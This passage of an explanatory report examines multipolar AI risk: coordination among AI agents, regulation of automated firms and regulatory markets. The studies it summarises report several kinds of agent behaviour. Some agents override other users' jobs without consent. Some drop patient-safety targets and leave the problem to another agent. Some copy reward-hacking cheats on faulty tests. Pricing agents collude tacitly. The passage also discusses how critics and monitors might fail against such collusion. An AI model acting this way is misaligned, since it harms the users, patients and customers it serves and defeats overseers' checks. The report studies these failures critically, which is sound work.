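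The cautious program also protects its owner, since it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It will cooperate with a wide range of programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, whereas an earlier, more fragile scheme required the opponent to be an exact copy. The result also holds without certainty. If each program cooperates with probability q and requires only a probability q of cooperation from the other, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 98% when q is 0.99.

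### What the result suggests for institutions

Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that have each adopted a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. Representatives inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, then sign a written prediction that both will cooperate. Members of both institutions read it, see that the inspection records support it, and cooperate. This works without a contract or enforcement because each institution had already committed to cooperate under these conditions.

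In the trusting case, two institutions may get along mainly because neither understands the other well enough to expect hostility, though both would turn hostile as soon as they expected it. If they open their records to each other, each may find good reason to expect hostility, and both will then turn hostile. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt the cautious policy before revealing their inner workings. Otherwise, structured transparency between rivals could do harm even if it worked perfectly.

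The theorems require that a rival can verify that the program a firm shows is the one it runs, and that the program is simple enough for others to prove things about. The companies in the Production Web fail the second condition, because a rival could read all their software's parameters and still prove nothing useful about what the companies will do next year. Cautious programs would refuse to cooperate with such a system, which gives firms some reason to build clearer ones, but a firm that earns far more with an opaque system may still choose it.

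Finding the proofs may be the easier part. Critch and colleagues describe searching through all possible texts in alphabetical order. This would take impossibly long, so they suggest trying likely proofs first. In 2022 they left open whether two cautious programs could finish their searches on an ordinary computer. AI systems have since become very good at finding proofs.

Another limitation is that both theorems cover only two parties. With the costs given earlier for the river factories' smoke, an agreement to stop it leaves its members better off only if at least seven of the ten firms join. Cautious programs would spare each firm the risk of being the only one to stop, but if four firms refused, the other six would have no reason to stop either.

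### Agents that share a resource

Current AI agents exchange messages to coordinate, much as people do, rather than proving theorems about one another before they act. They often coordinate badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave users with conflicting requests either one shared agent or a separate agent each, across 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five leading models. Every request was within the models' abilities, so any difference between the two arrangements should come from coordination.

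In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure usage. The budget was too small for all their jobs, and some jobs mattered much more than others. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 did about half as well or worse in each arrangement.

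The share of Sonnet agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. These runs usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so the agents often increased the total by overriding the people they were supposed to share with.

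In a second setting, patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, the shared Opus agent booked the urgent patient on time and found a new slot for the displaced one in 85% of cases, against 70% for the separate agents. In 80% of the urgent cases that the separate Opus agents missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, so missing information was not the main cause. In a third setting, groups ordered food or booked travel together, and the shared agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

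These agents were loyal to their users, and the group still did worse. That supports Critch's view that aligning each system with its owner is not enough. However, most of the losses came from inaction and confusion, which are milder problems than the contest for survival he describes. Competing firms would also find it hard to share a single agent as a remedy, since a program that planned production for all of them would amount to a monopoly.

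The fourth setting offers a better model. Four users wanted their software fixes merged before a deadline, but there was time for only some of the fixes. Separate Opus agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, and a shared agent achieved 92%. Paliskara and colleagues then told all the agents the release manager's order of priority and added a leader, who dropped the last item in its first message. The team reached 97%, and Opus agents with the priority list but no leader did about as well. With a public rule, the agents no longer needed a central planner, though someone with authority still had to write the rule.

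The successful rules were specific to each setting. At the clinic, strict booking instructions raised the Opus team's success rate from about 70% to 95%. For the group orders, giving one agent control of the checkout made almost no difference. Blocking the checkout until that agent had read its messages helped much more. Paliskara and colleagues caution that there may be nobody to appoint a leader or issue instructions when agents from different users run into each other.

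### Nobody responsible for the whole

Agents can also fail together when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

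Teams of agents chose savings more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a new task by testing one agent alone or by testing a team on a different task.

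Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data and less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they more often explained the problem away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

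Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The gap remained when agents reviewed one another's work, even with explicit instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and when every programmer was told to take personal responsibility for safety. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the complete system, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification increased the improvement to 32 points.

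The study covers only Claude models, but it clearly shows, on a small scale, a harm that depends more on roles than on the agents who fill them, since the same model filled every role. As with a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), changing the structure helped more than asking each participant to try harder. But a production web has no project manager, and no firm in it can rewrite another firm's code.

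### Cheating that spreads by example

A group can also lower the standards of agents that behave well alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code designed to pass the faulty test, but an honest agent could submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

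In the first experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, every agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents could also start cheating without an example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that were not told this.

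Catching the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that seeing the cheat in the record made cheating seem permitted and also showed agents a method that worked, and that a rejection removes only the apparent permission.

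In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% after three rounds. Early warnings worked far better than late ones. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated when the check had already accepted the cheat.

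One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Training can evidently produce an agent that doesn't copy other agents' cheating, so the agent-focused half of Critch's remedy still matters. Competing firms might imitate one another even more readily than these agents did, because a firm that copies a profitable abuse keeps the profit.

### Cooperation at the customer's expense

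This section has so far treated cooperation as the goal, but customers benefit when sellers don't cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma between two shops, "cooperate" can mean keeping the price high and "defect" can mean undercutting the other shop. Two cautious programs would use Löb's theorem to prove that neither will undercut the other, and both would charge more. The same method works equally well for fixing prices and for agreeing to keep a river clean.

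Critch rated research on training many agents together only 2 out of 10, partly because it could help machines cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of humans" and gradually replace them. Dafoe and colleagues also list exclusion and coercion among the possible harms of their proposed field.

Language models already show some of this behaviour when they set prices. In a standard model of price competition, sellers of the same product undercut one another until the price is close to cost. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for cases where algorithms keep prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments where firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating directly.

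Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how easily collusion between AI agents breaks down. They had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices over many rounds. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period, while impatient agents gave most weight to present profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
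| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A large and a small language model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient language model and a simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patient agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened the collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices further, and prices came close to the competitive level only with five sellers.

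How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices well above cost if they saw the full price history, including their rival's, and set a new price every round. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved toward competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who read only each agent's instructions could easily miss this.

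The laboratory markets are simple, but there is some evidence from a real one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). The study found that in local markets with two firms, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software was simpler than today's language models.

High prices are a lesser harm than the end of human control, and in Critch's story goods become very cheap. Collusion is still a concern because the skills that let automated firms agree on high prices would also let them agree on other things that outsiders dislike. For instance, the ten river firms could jointly refuse to supply any town that taxed them for polluting the water.

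### Drexler's case against collusion

Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion among AI systems even if they trust none of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a section of his 2019 report, he proposes dividing any large task among systems with different roles. Some compete to propose plans, and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan with the help of AI advisers, specialised agents carry out the steps, and monitoring systems check budgets and rules and report to people. A deception would have to involve every critic, since any one might expose it.

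Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can observe what the others do. It is also easier if it can succeed without every system taking part and if all of them have information about the situation. Developers can reverse all these conditions. They can use many different systems, restrict the messages between them, and give each a single task with no memory of earlier ones and only the information the task requires. Drexler points out that developers have practical reasons to do most of this anyway, for example because varied critics catch more mistakes.

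The pricing experiments broadly support him on information and memory. Agents colluded less when they had less data about their rivals, or when they worked from summaries. In Vaid's experiments, of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% among agents that started with an empty record.

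The evidence on the number and diversity of agents is less clear. Three sellers colluded more successfully than two, and a large and a small model colluded about as well as two equals. The cheating spread in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Adding Claude Opus 5.5 as a critic would probably have exposed it, but Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than a GPT model did. Developers who want diverse critics therefore have to test whether the models differ in the relevant way, and can't assume that a different brand or size is enough.

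Critics were better at blocking bad work than at making a whole system safe. Vaid's reviewer stopped almost every cheat from being accepted, which is what matters for Drexler's goal of getting trustworthy answers from untrustworthy parts. But the reviewers in the sepsis study failed to make the team's software safe, even when they were told to consider the whole system. The agent that succeeded was responsible for checking and also had the authority to make changes. Drexler's monitors report to people, so they would depend on those people having the time and power to act.

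However, neither study found a conspiracy. The agents in one study copied what seemed to work, and those in the other left the problem to somebody else. Drexler's conditions make it hard for systems to agree on a deception, but systems can fail together without an agreement. Dividing a task into narrow roles may even worsen diffusion of responsibility.

A stronger objection is that if twenty systems much more capable than these could all gain by cooperating against their users, each might work out what the others would do and cooperate without communicating. The result on open-source programs gives this objection some support, because the cautious programs cooperate in a single game without communicating. They can do so because they have each other's code. To prevent such cooperation, a developer would have to keep each system from having strategically useful knowledge of the others, which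 is the last of Drexler's conditions and probably the hardest to maintain. Systems that learned from the same public writing about AI may already know a good deal about one another.

His argument also assumes that somebody designs the arrangement. This is realistic inside a company or a government department, where one owner can assign roles and cut lines of communication, but nobody has that control across competing companies. Many markets have only a few large sellers, which may well rent their models from the same developers, watch one another's prices and interact every day for years. These conditions are close to those Drexler lists as helping collusion, and a firm that profits from them has no reason to change them.

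An outside authority could try to impose the opposite conditions, for example by restricting the data that rivals share. But restrictions that break up cartels can also break up useful agreements. When the Opus agents that shared a computing budget had no way to communicate, their result fell from 30% of the best possible to 7%. Firms that could not observe one another would find it hard to fix prices and equally hard to verify a promise to automate more slowly.

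## Regulating automated firms

Firms that profit from hasty automation have little reason to restrain themselves, so governments would have to restrain them. In Critch's Production Web, governments fail to do so because auditors cannot follow the companies' transactions, countries with looser rules outcompete stricter ones, and goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm to consumers. A government that overcame one obstacle could still be stopped by another, so a regulatory proposal needs to address all three.

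The missing paper trail may be the easiest problem to deal with. In Critch's scenario, companies escape auditors by switching to digital currencies, but many of these currencies keep a complete public record of payments. Auditors would probably have plenty of data but not know who was paying whom, or why. Requiring better reports would not be enough, because companies could move to countries that did not require them.

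### Cheap goods and the consumer welfare standard

US antitrust law does not forbid a company from being large. Since the late 1970s, courts have mostly applied the consumer welfare standard, under which a plaintiff must show that a company's conduct weakens competition in a way that harms consumers. Higher prices are the usual evidence, but lower output, worse quality and less innovation also count. Courts rarely punish low prices. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff who challenges them must prove that the company sold below cost and was likely to recoup its losses later by charging more.

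Suppose an automated factory makes a desk for $30 and sells it for $40, while a firm with human staff cannot make one for less than $90. The firm with human staff closes, and customers save money. The automated firm profits on every desk, so it has not sold below cost, and a judge would find no predatory pricing. A judge would reach the same verdict in each later industry, even if eventually no firm employed anybody, because prices do not reflect the loss of human control.

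The consumer welfare standard governs only antitrust cases, so Critch's story goes too far when it treats the standard as a barrier to legal action in general. A town can sue a factory that poisons its water, or rely on pollution laws, however cheap the factory's products are. The law does have a gap for harms that no single company causes, such as an economy that gradually stops needing people. To fill it, lawmakers would need a standard that does not depend on prices, and they would have to decide who must meet it.

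### Who is responsible when many firms cause the harm

Critch took up the question of responsibility with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify the ways in which AI could harm a whole society according to who is accountable. They borrow a method from safety engineers, who list possible failures by asking a series of yes-or-no questions:

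1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. If there is such a group, did it expect the technology to have a major impact? If not, the impact is bigger than expected, as when an experimental system leaks.
3. Did the group expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the technology is worse than expected.
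4. Did the group intend to hurt anyone? If not, it showed wilful indifference, accepting harm as a side effect of profit or influence.
5. Was the group acting for a state? The answer separates the use of AI as a weapon by governments from its use by criminals.

Critch and Russell's real example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell also retell the Production Web, a fictional case in which people cannot do this. In their version, the companies' software learned its objectives by imitating human business leaders, so it pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Even in the best ending, people shut the companies down together and then face decades of economic dislocation,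 possibly with famine.

The classification is useful because fines and lawsuits require a defendant. A government can fine each of the ten river factories for its own pollution, a plain case of wilful indifference. It would have trouble finding an offence in the loop where a miner, a steelmaker and a machine builder sell mainly to one another, because every sale is legal.

Some companies may get off too lightly under the first question, however. Even in the Production Web, the developers who sold the management software and the boards that stopped supervising it were identifiable. A legislature can also assign responsibility where nobody is obviously to blame. American law does this for toxic waste sites, where one company that contributed to the pollution may have to pay for the whole clean-up. That gives companies a reason to watch their partners, but they pay only after the damage occurs,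 which is too late if it is irreversible.

### A regulator for the whole algorithmic economy

Critch and Russell propose several policies, including regulating algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates food and medicines. They compare the harm from algorithms to that from lead in food, which can damage people's minds over the years even in small amounts. Customers cannot taste the lead, so they cannot protect themselves by shopping elsewhere. Companies would also have to account for their use of computing power, as they already do for money and controlled substances. Critch and Russell cite a proposal by Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, to make companies report any cluster of more than about 1,000 AI chips.

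These measures deal with one product or company at a time. Critch and Russell say that company audits will not prevent harm from the interaction of many firms, because no individual firm may be responsible for the pattern or even able to notice it. They therefore want one or more institutions to monitor what they call the algorithmic economy worldwide and assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. Government agencies, an international organisation, a professional body or the general public might do this monitoring. They would need a new technical discipline, combining control theory, economics, law and political theory, to interpret what they saw.

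This proposal addresses two of the obstacles fairly well. A test of whether people can still redirect production does not depend on prices, so an economy could not pass it just by producing cheap goods. Records that cover many firms are also feasible, at least within one industry. After the flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required exchanges and brokers to build a common record of orders for American shares and options. But Critch and Russell do not specify what the new institution could do if the economy failed its test, and an overseer that could only publish a warning would not have stopped the Production Web.

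They offer even less on countries with looser regulation. They warn that unless other places follow, laws such as Europe's privacy regulation may only determine where harmful algorithms operate.

### How a market for regulators would work

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch endorses another proposal as an attempt to create a RAAP that protects society. It comes from Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that private companies should compete to regulate AI, under government control:

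1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It does not dictate how to achieve them.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every firm in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It may choose which one, and may switch.
4. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors the firm and can impose fines. It might, for example, run its own software on data from the firm's cars to spot dangerous driving.
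5. The government audits the regulators. If one fails to deliver the outcomes, the government can suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

The government sets the standard that all regulators must meet, so they are supposed to compete on cost and convenience. The process is agent-agnostic in Critch's sense because it does not depend on any particular regulator; if one loses its licence, its clients move to another.

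Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, apply an updated version of the proposal to the risk that somebody uses a leading AI model to make a biological weapon. They suggest that the government announce a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license testers whose work justified high confidence that a model was not vulnerable to such misuse. The experts would begin with that general principle and add exact measurements as they learned more, so lawmakers would not have to rewrite a statute for each new model.

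### Could the market keep pace?

The main argument for regulatory markets is that they would draw private money and talent into regulation. Clark and Hadfield point out that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, when the budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. Governments cannot easily hire the engineers who understand AI best, and publicly employed engineers have little incentive to take risks on new tools. If every AI firm had to buy regulation, investors would pay to develop it, and some of the experts inside AI companies would leave to found regulators. These regulators would probably use AI to monitor AI.

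The scheme could help a great deal with the lack of a paper trail. A private regulator that found a cheap way to interpret an automated company's transactions would win customers. Clark and Hadfield also expect companies to share data more willingly with a private firm under contract than with the state. Low prices are not an obstacle either, because a government can require any outcome it chooses.

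The hard part is choosing an outcome that the government can trace to a particular regulator. Officials can count the accidents involving the cars that each regulator oversees. But suppose a government wants at least half of the economy's output to reach households, and the share falls to 40%. The miner, the steelmaker and the machine builder may each have a different regulator. Each regulator can truthfully report that its clients have paying customers, so the government has no fair way to decide which regulator's licence to revoke. It could put all three companies under one regulator, but if the web of companies spanned the whole economy, that regulator would have to oversee all of it and would have no competitors.

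### Regulators that depend on the firms they regulate

A regulator that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient with them. The result is called regulatory capture, and Clark and Hadfield examine two bad cases of it.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. From the 1930s, American regulators used the ratings to decide what banks could buy. In the 1970s, the agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors. The SEC protected approved agencies from lawsuits over wrong ratings, and in 2006 Congress barred the SEC from regulating how they produced the ratings. Just before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that soon proved nearly worthless. Clark and Hadfield cite evidence that Standard & Poor's, after errors hurt its reputation, recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. The government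 could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, because too many financial rules relied on the ratings.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing select and manage the people who checked its aircraft on the agency's behalf. In 2015, a government review found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work for manufacturers, and had reviewed the work of 9 of them in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 because of software that employees had worried about, but managers had discouraged them from reporting their concerns.

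Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulators must be independent of the firms they regulate and that the government must pay for serious oversight. They think their scheme makes oversight easier, because officials would watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and regulators would have an incentive to expose rivals who cheat. But they concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, since there would be too few customers to support several regulators. The development of the most capable models is close to that situation. The updated paper adds that the scheme cannot give a government the political will to regulate.

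### Paying a regulator that catches nobody

How regulators are paid could therefore decide whether the scheme works. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a regulatory market in which the government also pays regulators. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection tools, which reduce its profit by 1 unit. AI companies see this choice, then decide whether to take safety precautions or skip them and develop faster. In the main example, a regulator that invests in the tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while one that doesn't never catches any.

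Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in the model, because companies take precautions when they face a good regulator. The good regulator has then paid for its tools but has no unsafe companies to catch, so it earns no bounties. Regulators learn to stop buying the tools, and companies go back to skipping precautions.

Bova and colleagues recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays every regulator by default, and takes the payment back from any that missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. Investing in good tools is then worthwhile if

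g > c / (1 − p²)

where g is the payment, c is the extra cost of good tools and p is a cheap regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The chance is squared because two companies compete in each contest, and the regulator has to catch both to keep its payment. If p is 0 and c is 1, any payment above 1 is enough. If a cheap regulator caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, since the cheap regulator would sometimes keep its money by luck.

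With a payment of 1.2 and companies that behave safely only under a good regulator, the profits come out as follows:

| Incentive | Good regulator | Cheap regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Payment of 1.2, withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

The government can also set detection rates or payments too high. In the settings they studied, Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 60% brought companies' behavior closest to what society would prefer. Above that rate, regulators deterred companies from some risks worth taking, and very generous payments had a similar effect. The payment of 1.2 is also too low when companies skip precautions whatever the regulator does. A good regulator would catch both companies only 36% of the time, so it could expect to keep 0.43 units, less than half of what its tools cost. The payment would have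 to exceed about 2.8 to cover the cost of good tools.

Vigilant incentives depend heavily on someone discovering what the regulators missed, and Bova and colleagues say the government would have to keep a strong monitoring capacity of its own. Discovery seems manageable for a car crash or a leaked weapon design, because the failure becomes visible sooner or later. A slow shift of production away from human needs may not become visible, and by the time officials noticed it, taking back a payment would achieve little. The model also assumes a single government that can make companies comply, so it leaves out competition between countries.

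### Outside auditors by the end of December

Some lawmakers have taken up parts of the idea. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Supporters of such bills often call these bodies independent verification organisations. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, and those certified would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Clark and Hadfield would give firms no such choice. A voluntary certificate mainly appeals to companies that fear being sued, and the firms in a production web may do nothing they could be sued for until very late.

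The US government has chosen a looser arrangement. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation later. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

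The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Set beside Clark and Hadfield's scheme, these commitments leave most of the government's work to the companies:

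| Regulatory market | White House accord |
|---|---|
| Government sets the required outcomes | Companies adopt minimum internal standards |
| Government licenses private regulators | No licensing among the published commitments |
| Law obliges firms to buy a regulator's services | Companies promise to hire an outside auditor |
| Government audits the regulators | A committee of each company's board aims to review compliance |

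Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. When no licence depends on the audit, a company that chooses and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as a borrower that paid for its own credit rating.

The auditors could still do some good. The promised controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as AI models had done during security tests a few months earlier. An auditor who found such a weakness could help a company fix it before release.

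But an audit of OpenAI would cover only OpenAI. Thousands of businesses could be running well-behaved copies of its model and trading more and more with one another without this appearing in OpenAI's safety records. Those businesses did not sign the accord, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. Even an audit of the right company may find nothing. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, a company's automated testing system learns to gain users by making people cause problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. An employee arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot interpret the system and no law requires the company to make it intelligible, so they find no fault and the company carries on.

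### Do countries with strict rules lose?

None of these measures would help for long if automated firms moved abroad to escape them. Clark and Hadfield expect governments to delay or abandon regulation to stay competitive, and the European Union has already postponed some of its AI rules.

Hadfield and Clark point out that China adopted binding AI rules early, in reply to American opponents of regulation who often argue that China will not regulate AI and will therefore win the race. A 2021 regulation required companies to register recommendation algorithms with the state, and prohibited unsafe or unfair conditions for workers scheduled by software, such as delivery drivers. Rules on AI-generated media and on generative AI followed in 2023. A technical standard also requires developers to test that their models refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of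 those they should answer.

China has regulated AI while racing to develop it. This weakens the claim that competition between countries makes rules impossible, but it does not show that countries will adopt the rules a production web calls for. The Chinese government began by regulating algorithms largely to keep control of public discussion online, and some observers whom Hadfield and Clark cite think the rules give the public little protection. A government that accepts some drawbacks of regulation to protect its own power may be less willing to slow down factories that make the country rich.

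For research on races to the top, Critch cites Will Hunt's 2020 study of aviation safety. Hunt also stresses that competition is likely to work differently in each industry. Airlines have good reasons to value safety, since crashes are public and frighten customers. National regulators can also correct one another. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. But competition can also weaken aviation safety, as it did when Boeing developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. Most of what helps in aviation is missing from Critch's story, in which customers are very happy for years while the harm builds gradually and falls on customers and non-customers alike.

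Countries can also avoid some of the competition by sharing regulators. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private companies that check facial recognition systems for unequal treatment, some by examining the training data, some by running statistical tests and one by using juries. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the company that uses juries, and the United Arab Emirates rejects those that examine training data. A developer that passes one of the statistical tests can sell in all three countries, though each country keeps its own targets.

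Medical device regulation provides a working precedent. After trying for 18 years to agree on uniform rules and failing, regulators set up a programme in which a private auditor checks a manufacturer once against every participating country's requirements. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the result. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield add that an auditor would find it much harder to capture five governments than one.

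A country that stays outside such a programme can still undercut it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends in a 2026 report on automated AI research that policies should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. It wants American transparency laws and joint guidelines with China, but also stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and leave more time to manage the risks. The export controls could give the United States room for stricter rules, but they would also give China reason to hurry and to doubt the guidelines.

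A strict country's strongest leverage is access to its market. Suppose an automated company earns 30% of its profits there, and the country will admit it only if it follows certain rules worldwide. The company should comply as long as the rules cost it less than 30% of its profits. If it later sells mostly to other automated companies elsewhere, and the strict country provides only 3% of its profits, it will leave if the rules cost more than 3%. Firms in a production web depend less and less on human customers, so governments that want to use this leverage have to do it early.

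## Reducing the competitive pressure to remove people from production

A regulated firm keeps looking for ways around the rules as long as breaking them wins customers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch therefore proposes reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" as well as policing firms, but he leaves others to work out what that level would be in each industry.

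### What a tolerable level could mean

Competitive pressure could be defined as tolerable if a firm can keep people in control and stay in business. The automated factory from the antitrust example makes a desk for $30 and sells it for $40. Suppose that employing managers who understand the software's decisions and can overrule them adds $2 to the cost of each desk. The factory still earns $8 per desk and can easily afford the managers. If rivals push the price down to $31, employing the managers turns a $1 profit into a $1 loss, and the firm has to dismiss them or close.

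In this example, preserving jobs costs far more than preserving human control. The firm with human staff could not make a desk for less than $90, so a government that wanted to save it would have to tax automated desks by about $60 each. Buyers would pay $90 instead of $40, and the tax would have to rise whenever automation became cheaper. The tolerable level therefore depends on whether a government wants to protect control or jobs.

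Regulators could estimate the pressure by measuring how much more firms earn after they drop a human check, and how often firms that keep the check go out of business. These comparisons can mislead, because the firms that drop checks may be better run anyway. In one industry, however, researchers have measured the reward for speed fairly directly and designed a rule to remove it.

### A race over milliseconds

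High-frequency trading firms use computers to react to price changes in a fraction of a second. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York, both of which follow the same index of 500 large American companies. When one price moves, the other soon follows, and a trader who acts before it does can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk. Competition among traders shortened these opportunities from typically about 97 milliseconds in 2005 to about 7 in 2011, but the profit on each stayed roughly the same.

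Firms therefore kept paying for speed. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) gives the example of a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago, begun in 2010, which cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13 and was soon obsolete. A company's prospects hardly change in three milliseconds, so the spending did little for anyone except the firm that was briefly ahead.

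The prize exists because most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose ten equally fast firms are watching the same news, and one of them has offered to sell a share for $100. The news raises the share's value to $101. The seller rushes to withdraw its offer while the other nine rush to accept it, and the exchange acts on whichever message it receives first. The seller has a 90% chance of losing the dollar, even though it is as fast as the others. To cover such losses, firms that offer to trade with the public set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, which raises the cost of trading for ordinary investors.

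### How batch auctions remove the prize

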